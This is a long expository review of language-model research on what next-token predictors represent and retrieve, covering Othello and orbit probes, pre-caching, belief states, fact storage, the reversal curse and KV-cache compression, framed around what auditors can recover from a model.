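Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested models trained on next-token prediction by giving them new questions. They assigned each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on 100 examples of move sequences with the labels of the resulting boards. Then they looked at its answers for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and calculated two measures:

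- **Respecting state (R-IB)** is high if the model gives the same answer to two move sequences that lead to the same board.
- **Distinguishing state (D-IB)** is high if the model's answers to sequences that lead to different boards do not consistently agree.

Both measures are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model needs to do well on both, because one that always gave the same answer would respect state perfectly without distinguishing between any states.

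They ran the same test on a simpler world, a line of five positions along which an agent steps left, steps right or stays put. A step off either end is illegal, so the three middle positions have the same legal moves. The last two columns of the table split D-IB by whether the two different states have the same legal moves. RNNs and LSTMs are recurrent networks, and the Mamba models are newer designs that also carry a state forward.

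| World | Network | R-IB | D-IB | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.740 | 0.844 |
| Line | LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Line | Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.626 | 0.710 |
| Line | Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.933 |
| Line | Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.778 | 0.920 |
| Othello | RNN | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
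| Othello | LSTM | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Othello | Transformer | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Othello | Mamba | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Othello | Mamba-2 | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

On their original task, all of these models' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time in Othello and always in the line task. But every model was more likely to treat two states alike if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still had the same legal moves as the true board.

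These results don't show that the models had lost the rest of the board. A low R-IB means that the model separated sequences it could have merged, so it isn't evidence of lost information. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers of the usual design almost never merge two different inputs completely, so a fine-tuned transformer can pick up on the order of the moves as well as the board. A low D-IB is better evidence of merging, but it depended on how many examples the model received. With 500 examples instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB in Othello rose from 0.624 to 0.853, although its R-IB fell to 0.578, so the distinctions must still have been available to fine-tuning.

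Training on next moves also helped with more natural questions about the board. After fine-tuning, the transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. The inductive bias probe therefore measures which distinctions a model uses by default when it has few examples of a new question. An auditor with few labelled examples would also have to contend with these defaults.

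### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It did so almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to give the size of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which in Newton's law is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what rule the model was following, they searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. The same search recovered the correct law in all five samples from a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

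Part of this failure is unsurprising. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network can predict the orbit well without representing that mass, and the orbit provides little evidence about it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers got nearly the same result with a model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. They also tested a model on the planets of our solar system, scaling the forces so that the masses dropped out. The answer then depended only on the planet's distance and direction from the sun, which can be calculated from the coordinates in the input. The model's answers were still poor. Its training had not led it to compute forces from the information it had, and a few labelled examples didn't change this.

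### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The Othello results don't explain why a model trained to predict the next move would represent discs that have no effect on that move. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways activations at one position can become useful at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help later, even though it doesn't help with the next token. With "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

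Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because a transformer's prediction at position 50 draws on its activations at position 10, so training to reduce the error at position 50 also changes what the model computes at position 10. Wu and colleagues blocked this effect with myopic training, which treats the activations at earlier positions as fixed. A myopic model can still use earlier activations, but it isn't trained to make them more useful to later positions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one measures how much pre-caching helps.

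They first tried this on an artificial task that was designed to require pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the answer is simply xₙ. If it is on, the answer is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

A two-layer transformer would struggle to compute ten sines in one layer. The task is easy if each position n computes its own sine, sin(10xₙ), in the first layer and later positions add these sines up in the second, though sin(10xₙ) never helps with the answer at position n itself.

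The ordinary models still learned to compute the sine, and linear probes could recover it from their activations. This happened even when the switch was on at only 1% of positions, which gave each sine about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. At that rate, the ordinary model's loss, divided by the share of positions where the switch was on, was 0.096. The myopic model's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 a model would get by always answering zero. The ordinary model did better when the switch was on 30% of the time, with a loss of 0.003 on the same scale.

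Pre-caching mattered much less for real text. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, so the myopic model gave a typical correct token about 11% less probability. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit of context without any pre-caching. This favours the breadcrumbs account for a model as small as GPT-2.

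When they repeated the comparison on the Pythia language models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. However, they started from models that had already been trained in the ordinary way, so some of the gap may reflect how much myopic training disrupted what the models had learned.

### Where useless features come from

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced how training produces particular features, including those that represent the squares of an Othello board. They call a feature useless at a given position if an optimal next-token predictor would not need it there.

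Their method splits up the gradient, which gives the direction in which each training step adjusts the weights. Take the activations at one position and one layer. The gradient is the sum of three parts:

1. The direct part comes from the effect of these activations on the prediction of the very next token.
2. The pre-cached part comes from their effect on predictions at later positions, which look back at them.
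3. The shared part comes from everything that does not pass through these activations. It can still change them, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If the network learns to compute something where it is useful, it will tend to compute it elsewhere too.

The researchers separate the parts by calculating the gradient twice, once normally and once with the chosen activations treated as constants. The difference between the two results is the part that passed through those activations.

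In the earlier example, the direct part gives the network no reason to represent the edge disc's colour on Black's turn. The pre-cached part does give it a reason, because the colour will help predict White's move. The shared part does too, because in other games the colour of the disc on that square affects the next move.

Rofin and colleagues trained a small Othello transformer and fitted a linear probe to find the direction in its activations that represented each square. They then repeated the training exactly, with the same starting weights and the same games in the same order. At each step they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation of the square, and they added up these contributions over the whole of training. They counted an occupied square as useful if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves. The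 table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals:

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helped the network represent useful squares but had no clear effect on useless ones. The network learned the useless squares anyway because the other two parts, the shared part and pre-caching, supported them. The shared part seems to have contributed more than pre-caching, although their intervals overlap slightly. Probes read useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the difference was larger in later layers. In a myopic version of the network, the board was much harder to decode.

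This reconciles the two Othello findings. Li, Nanda and their colleagues could decode the whole board because training supports representing every square to some extent. Training gives extra support to the squares that affect legal moves, which makes them more prominent. This is why Vafa and colleagues found that models tend to merge boards with the same legal moves. A model that learns a new question from a few examples will probably rely on the most prominent differences first, which would also explain why more examples helped the transformer tell boards apart.

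The numbers are less certain than the general explanation. They come from one training run and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The researchers describe the results for individual squares as quite noisy.

The importance of the shared part helps auditors. A model may represent information at a position even when that information isn't useful there or later, because the same computation was useful elsewhere in training.

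### Children's stories and Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues then trained small four-layer transformers on language, using TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so models without pre-caching typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability. The gap of 0.76 is about six times what Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. The two experiments used different texts, and the story models were smaller and trained on far fewer passages, so it isn't clear which difference explains the larger gap.

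The models' representations of grammar did not depend on pre-caching. Probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, and the direct part of the gradient contributed much more to these features than pre-caching did. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the original story, which the models had to infer from the content because they saw only 64-token extracts. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than the direct part did.

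Retraining a large model to trace its gradients would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 2 billion parameters, the researchers used an approximation. They took about 14,500 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer. (A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.) They removed each feature at a token where it was strongly active and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The ratio

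Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

is high for features that mainly matter later. It ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. Features to do with code, mathematics or the structure of a text were more likely than others to have extreme values in either direction. The highest value belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in programs, which makes sense because a definition affects code many lines below it.

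Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma's activations, and found that it relied less on features with a high Q than on the others. They take this as strong evidence that models can predict several tokens ahead because of breadcrumbs, not planning. But pre-cached features may hold intermediate results, like the sines in the artificial task, which don't identify any future token until the model has processed them further. There is also some evidence that language models do plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that represents a goal in advance and uses it to shape the rest of a line of text.

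### Belief states and the whole future

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory of optimal prediction to this question. It uses hidden Markov models, which are simple sources of text that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens, and its belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. This is the same kind of object as the posterior in Wentworth's theorem.

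One of their sources repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "0, 1". Only one explanation fits, so the random bit must come next. If the observer sees "1, 0" instead, two explanations are equally likely. Either the 0 was the random bit and the next token is 0, or the 1 was the random bit and the next token is 1.

| Tokens seen | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the token after that is 0 |
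|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 25% |

The next-token prediction is the same in both cases, but the belief states differ, and so do the predictions for the token after that. A recurrent network that merged the two cases would make avoidable mistakes one step later. A transformer could look back at the original tokens, so in theory it doesn't strictly need to keep the cases apart at this position.

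The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained kept belief states distinct even when they led to the same next-token prediction. One transformer learned from a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. This source has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. The researchers used linear regression to find the belief states in the network's activations, then measured the distance between each pair. These distances closely matched those between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched the differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

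This structure appeared only in the combined activations of all four layers. Even the last layer didn't contain it on its own, where information that doesn't affect the next token has no further use at that position. A probe on one layer could therefore miss information that the network holds across several. A linear probe could also fail. One transformer, built by hand, predicts this source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so the linear form results from how training works and isn't required by the task.

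The theory also helps to explain Othello. A board determines the probabilities of all future moves in a random game, not just the next one, so predicting the whole game requires distinctions that predicting the next move doesn't. There are far too many possible boards for a network to give each one its own dimension, so it would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict which distinctions it would keep. Shai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that if a model's training text came from many different users, predicting it well would similarly involve working out which user is writing.

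Large language models also seem to track belief states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models, without further training, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly invented. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model. For many of the hidden Markov models, the probes recovered more of the belief state from the activations than a linear map could from the correct next-token probabilities.

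Some of that accuracy came from general properties of the activations, since probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences with only short-range patterns. To test whether the models used the belief states, Balcells and colleagues changed the activations at the last ten positions to represent different beliefs, and the models' predictions shifted to match. But a belief state includes all the information needed to predict the next token, and changing that information alone could have caused the shift. It is still unresolved whether the models use the rest of the belief state to predict later tokens.

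## Facts stored in weights and the questions that can retrieve them

A model can work out an Othello board from the moves it has just read, but it can give a stranger's birthday from their name alone only if training has stored the link in its weights. That link may help with some questions and not others. If a model completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town, it has reproduced a training text, which shows only that it can produce the town after those words. Answering "Which city was Lincoln born in?" requires producing the town after different words.

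Models trained on the internet are a poor test of this difference, because someone may have asked and answered the same question online.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people. Each had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and worked in the city where the employer had its headquarters. Each biography gave these six facts in that order, one per sentence, and named the person only in the first. The researchers also wrote six questions about each person, such as "What major did Anya Briar Forger study?" They trained small language models from scratch on everyone's biography, but on questions about just half of the people. They then tested the models with questions about the other half, so the answers had to come from the biographies.

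A model answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly when the biographies and questions appeared together throughout training, but only 9.7% when it learned all the biographies first and the questions afterwards. Yet the second model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly and could answer nearly all the questions it had trained on. A model more than five times as large, which saw each biography 1,350 times, also failed on the test questions.

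Changing the biographies solved the problem without any change to the questions:

| Biographies each model learned before the questions | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| One per person, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five per person, reworded but in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five per person, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
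| Five per person, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Varying the order of the facts helped more than varying their wording, but only when the model saw each person's facts in several orders. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that random order is crucial and that some variety in wording is necessary.

### Where a fact is attached

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. They ran biographies through the trained models and tried to read each fact from the activations at several points in the text. If a model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe identified the employer almost every time at the word just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. If the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the person's name had appeared. Another probe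 was given only the name, and its accuracy closely matched the models' accuracy in answering questions after fine-tuning.

The model trained on fixed biographies had linked the employer to all the facts before it, rather than to the name. This worked well in training because the model no longer needed the name by the time it had to predict an employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or 13.4 million combinations, so those two facts alone identify more than 99% of the 100,000 people.

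Shuffling the facts puts the employer first in one biography out of six, where the model has to predict it from the name alone. That is almost the same task as answering "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" Varied text can therefore add a question to the query distribution even if nobody writes it as a question.

The model doesn't need this practice for every person. With five random orders, the employer comes first at least once for only about 60% of people, too few to explain an accuracy of 96.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this more directly by adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuning on questions about them. Accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their own biographies had not changed. Ordinary books and Wikipedia articles did not have this effect, so the model seems to learn a way of storing facts that carries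 over only to similar texts.

These experiments are strong evidence against the retrieval claim for facts in weights. The model could recite the facts, so its weights contained them, but neither fine-tuning nor a probe could retrieve most of them from a name. This failure is not necessarily permanent in every model, since *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that language models can learn to generalize from facts they memorised by rote. But *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) found a "knowing-using gap" after fine-tuning on new facts. Models could repeat the facts but did worse on different questions that required them, much as Park's network could give distances to its new cities but not answer other questions about them.

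### Learning the questions first

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried a practical remedy on the pretrained model Llama-2. They used Wikipedia articles about 2023, whose contents were mostly new to the model, and tested it on questions about 256 films.

The usual method is to train on the articles and then on examples of questions and answers. Trained this way, the 7-billion-parameter version learned to predict the film articles almost perfectly but answered only 30.3% of the test questions correctly. It answered 72.2% correctly when the relevant article was in its prompt.

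Pre-instruction-tuning changes the order. The model first learns questions and answers about other films, then studies those questions together with the matching articles, and only then reads the new articles. For example, it might learn who edited *Oppenheimer*, study that question alongside the article containing the answer, and later read about *Barbie*. The method raised accuracy to 48.1%. A version that skipped the first step raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 46.4% to 62.7%.

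The order itself affected accuracy, which in one comparison was 38.2% when the practice questions came before their articles and 27.2% when they came after. Forgetting doesn't explain the usual method's poor result, because repeating the new articles during the question stage left accuracy at 30.2%. The benefit also carried over between subjects. When all the practice material was about subjects other than film, the smaller model scored 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the usual method.

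Even the usual method scored higher here than the 9.7% that Allen-Zhu and Li found with one fixed biography per person. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's original training already included many questions and answers. A model may therefore answer an auditor's question better if it was trained on other questions of the same form.

More recent methods often rewrite the documents instead. *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) teaches new facts entirely through instructions and responses. *SPA* (2026) reports that accuracy on one set of questions was only 58.2% with five synthetic texts per passage and improved with more texts, in experiments that used up to 3,200 per passage. Evidently, it is still much easier to get a model to reproduce a document than to answer any question someone might ask about it.

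### The reversal curse

Training a model on many wordings of a fact doesn't help it answer the reverse question if every wording has the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each in 30 wordings that all put the name first. When they gave the model the description and asked for the name, it was never right, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. When the training facts put the description first, the model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time but failed to produce the description from the name.

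The training loss explains much of why a model can fail to recall a fact in reverse. Training on a sentence that starts with a name rewards the model for predicting the description from the name, but never the name from the description. The reverse question therefore has zero weight in the query distribution, even though any reader would say that the sentence answers it. The model can reverse a fact that appears in its prompt, so it doesn't lack the logic.

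Later work supports this explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that models fail because of the order of the text, not because they misunderstand inverse relations, and that training on both orders largely removes the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) get a similar result by also training on reversed text, with names kept intact. They note that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because many facts are rare.

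*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that hide part of a text and make the model fill it in. A model trained with one such method answered 86.4% of reverse questions about invented celebrities correctly. But when the researchers never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they tried this. Even in the models that could answer reverse questions, a fact and its reverse had very different activations. The training seems to have added another entry for the reverse question instead of creating one fact that works in both directions.

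The curse is milder in recent models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Calderon and colleagues found a smaller gap for GPT-5. Among facts it had stored, it recalled 82.9% when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. The two tests used different facts, so they don't measure progress precisely.

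Calderon and colleagues also found that models did at least about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones in multiple-choice tests. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model that learned only one direction could also answer correctly. If "Oasis" is one of the options, it can start from the band and check whether the Boardwalk club follows. An auditor who can list the possible answers may therefore be able to retrieve a fact with a multiple-choice question when an open question fails.

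### Competition for capacity

A model can also fail because it never stored the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter if each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it appears 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks.

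In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings and found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorising them. This measures raw storage, whereas the biographies measure facts that a model can produce when prompted with varied wordings. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports estimates from 0.72 to about 2.2 bits per parameter, including the parameters that represent the tokens in the count.

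Which facts a model stores can depend on the mix of its training text as well as its total capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 1.28 million invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with 410 million parameters. When biographies made up 30% of the training text, a model learned almost none of the facts, but at 40% it learned about 80% of them.

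The model trained on 30% biographies had enough capacity to store them all. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) puts the facts about one person in biographies of this kind at about 47.6 bits. All the biographies would then need about 61 million bits, while a model of this size could hold about 820 million at 2 bits per parameter. More training didn't solve the problem. A model with 70 million parameters saw each of 320,000 biographies about 3,000 times and still learned almost nothing from them when they made up 20% of its training data.

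Gu and colleagues explain this as competition. If a fact comes up with frequency f in the training text, each bit of it that the model stores lowers the average loss by f. The model could use the same bit to predict web text better. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A·M^(−α), where A, C and α are constants. One more bit then lowers that loss by

αA / M^(α+1).

A model that makes the best use of its capacity stores the fact only if f exceeds this threshold, ignoring a small correction for the share of web text. The information bottleneck gave the same kind of rule, with 1/β as the threshold. Whether a fact is worth storing depends on what else could use the capacity, as it does for features in the toy model of superposition. All the biographies appeared equally often, so they crossed the threshold together, which is why learning began so suddenly.

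The theory has an odd consequence, that a model might learn more facts if its developers delete some of them. Gu and colleagues tested this on the 1.28 million biographies. They removed people at random but kept the total share of biographies in the training text the same, so the remaining people came up more often:

| Biographies kept | How often each comes up, compared with keeping all | Facts learned, as a share of those about all 1.28 million people |
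|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | almost none |
| 62.5% | 1.6 times | almost none |
| 56.25% | 1.78 times | 39.81% |
| 50% | 2 times | 37.46% |
| 25% | 4 times | 23.53% |

The threshold was therefore between 1.6 and 1.78 times the original frequency. Just above it, the model learned 71% of the facts about the 720,000 people left in its training data, equivalent to every fact about 510,000 people. Removing more people raised the share it learned to 94% but reduced the total number of facts learned.

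A model can also store facts better when a label marks the text they come from as worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk cut a model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 when each fact appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

### What larger models and reasoning recover

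Larger models store rarer facts. In experiments that varied how often facts appeared, Gu and colleagues found that the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power of 1.152, close to the theory's prediction of 1.283. A model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. They saw a similar trend in three families of open models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact comes up.

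Calderon and colleagues' results agree with this. The share of facts that were missing fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. But scale improved recall less, and rare facts were still harder to recall in a model large enough to store them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, nearly as many as from popular ones (99.5%). Without reasoning first, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

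When models designed to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. Reasoning first also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models answer questions that need no deduction. Some of the benefit comes from extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. More of the benefit comes from recalling related facts. They extracted these facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off, which restored most of the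 benefit.

The invented biographies suggest how recalling related facts might help a model answer a question. If a model associates someone's employer with their university and major, recalling those first recreates the context in which it learned the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to answer immediately, but a model that could recite the whole biography first might find the answer in its own text. However, Gekhman and colleagues found that a model was more likely to answer wrongly if it had invented facts before answering.

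So the early experiments exaggerate how much a current model fails to retrieve when it has time to reason. Even with reasoning, though, frontier models in Calderon and colleagues' tests could not reliably answer questions about 11–12% of the facts, and those facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training. A fact that appears once in an obscure document is much less likely to be stored at all, and if it isn't stored, reasoning can recover it only if the model can infer it from something else.

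## Text read before the question is known

People often give a language model a document before asking about it. The model has less need to anticipate the question if it can go back to the text.

A transformer can. At each position and layer it computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and saves them in the key-value cache. A later position computes a third list, a query vector q, and gives each earlier position i a weight proportional to

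exp(q · kᵢ / √d),

where kᵢ is that position's key and d is the length of the key. The later position then receives the weighted average of the values. The keys and values for a passage can't depend on a question that follows it, but the question determines which of them the model draws on.

Once a recurrent model has read a passage, it can't go back to it, so it can answer questions only from its fixed-size internal state. This is the situation in Wentworth's theorem, where the summary is made before the task is known.

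### Memory of a fixed size

*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to say when Galileo moved to Florence. If the question comes before Galileo's biography, a recurrent model needs to keep only one fact from it. If the question comes afterwards, the model has to keep every fact that someone might ask about.

They connect this to set disjointness, a classic problem in computer science. A program reads a set A and then a set B, and must decide whether they share an element. Suppose A and A′ are two different possible first sets. At least one element belongs to only one of them. If B contains only that element, the right answer after A differs from the right answer after A′, so the program's memory must also differ after reading each set. The program therefore needs a separate memory state for every possible first set.

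If the elements come from a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, storing a set of 10 takes about 88 bits and storing a set of 1,000 takes about 2,041. When the small set comes first, the program can store it and check each element of the large set as it arrives, but when the large set comes first, the program has to store the whole large set.

Reading everything twice removes the disadvantage of reading the large set first, because the program has already stored the small set when it reads the large one again. Arora and colleagues prove that some recurrent designs then need memory proportional only to the size of the smaller set, though other designs don't benefit.

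Repeating the document and question in the prompt raised average accuracy on six tasks by 11.0 points across 16 existing language models, most of them recurrent. The largest Mamba model's average rose from 42.8% to 52.6%. Its accuracy on trivia questions fell slightly, perhaps because it could already answer many of them from its weights.

Two of the 16 models were transformers, and they gained 8.6 and 10.0 points. A transformer keeps the keys and values for every token, so a shortage of memory can't explain these gains. But on the second reading, its states for the document can take the question into account. The second reading also adds computation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

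### The order of the prompt in transformers

Transformers can do worse when the question comes before the passage, so knowing the question while reading isn't the only thing that affects their accuracy. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 transformers with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, but 54.5% when it came after them, which is about the same as with no passage.

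Ok and Lee's explanation is that a model given the options first computes its states for them before it reads the passage. Those states can't record how well the passage supports each option. The last position can draw on both the passage and the options, but it has to compare them in the single step that produces the answer.

Several tests support this. Encoder-only models, in which every position can draw on every other, had almost no gap between the two orders. In the transformers, repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points, and copying in the option states from the better order recovered 6.0. Letting the models reason before answering cut the gap to 7.5 points, because the reasoning comes after both the passage and the options.

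None of these changes closed the gap, so it may have other causes. One possibility is that models see more text in which the passage comes first. Ok and Lee argue against this because the gap was the same before and after instruction tuning, but ordinary pretraining text could have the same bias.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, studied how a model finds the answer to a question in a passage it has already read. For lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", Zhou measured how the model's state at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from what Alice eats to what Bob eats. The average change over many such lists is a direction that roughly represents "the second fact instead of the first".

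Zhou then used new lists of four facts with different names and foods. He asked about one fact and added the direction for another. The Qwen model answered with the other fact 84.1% of the time, Gemma 53.9% and Llama 36.2%. Random directions of the same length almost never had this effect.

The direction depends on the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. In all three models, states for questions about people like Carol were closer to the pattern for the second fact in at least 96% of cases.

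In these models, the question's state in the middle-to-late layers mainly indicates where to look, and the passage supplies the content, so the model doesn't need to guess the question in advance. But Zhou's questions were all about facts the text stated outright. The model couldn't look up a property of the whole conversation, such as whether it is a test, in any single place in the text.

### Compressing the cache with and without the question

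The cache grows with the text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a text of 128,000 tokens, it takes up 84 gigabytes. Engineers therefore try to keep only some of its entries. If they want to reuse the smaller cache for many questions, they have to choose the entries before they know the questions.

*How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measures how much existing methods depend on seeing the question. It tests them on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts planted in a long text, with between 25% and 90% of the cache removed. The table shows each method's average lead, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the best of three simple rules, which was usually to keep the start of the text and the most recent tokens.

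| Method | How it decides what to keep | Lead when it sees the question | Lead when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | Attention from the last 64 tokens | +0.132 | −0.066 |
| AdaKV | The same, with the budget divided between attention heads | +0.154 | −0.018 |
| TOVA | Attention from the last token | +0.198 | +0.095 |
| Expected Attention | An estimate of future query vectors | −0.027 | −0.051 |
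| KeyDiff | How unusual each key is | +0.183 | +0.171 |

SnapKV's score drops the most when the question is hidden, because the question normally fills the 64-token window SnapKV uses to estimate importance. Without the question, that window holds the end of the document, which may be unrelated to what someone asks later. In one of the hardest cases, with 90% of the cache removed, SnapKV scored 0.230 with the question visible and 0.077 with it hidden. The full cache scored 0.993.

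*The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for models whose attention can pick out single tokens, a compressor with no information about future questions can't guarantee errors that shrink faster than those of random sampling as the budget grows. A compressor that knows how often different questions will come up can do much better.

Suppose a phone book has 100 unrelated numbers and a compressor can keep only five. Whichever five it keeps, the questions might all be about the other 95. But if 90% of questions are about the same five people, a compressor designed for this pattern can keep their numbers and answer 90% of the questions, while one that keeps five numbers at random would answer 5% on average.

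This is a worst-case result, and real questions aren't arbitrary. KeyDiff doesn't use the question, but it keeps tokens that differ from the rest of the text, which in effect assumes that people will ask about unusual details. That assumption fits RULER, where the planted facts stand out from repetitive filler. Luo and colleagues found that on more natural text, KeyDiff still usually beat the simple rules, but other methods sometimes did better.

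### Guessing the questions

Expected Attention makes its guess explicit. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025), in *Expected Attention*, assume that future query vectors follow a bell curve, whose mean μ and covariance Σ they estimate from the model's activations. The average unnormalised weight on a key k is then

exp( μ·k/√d + kᵀΣk/(2d) ).

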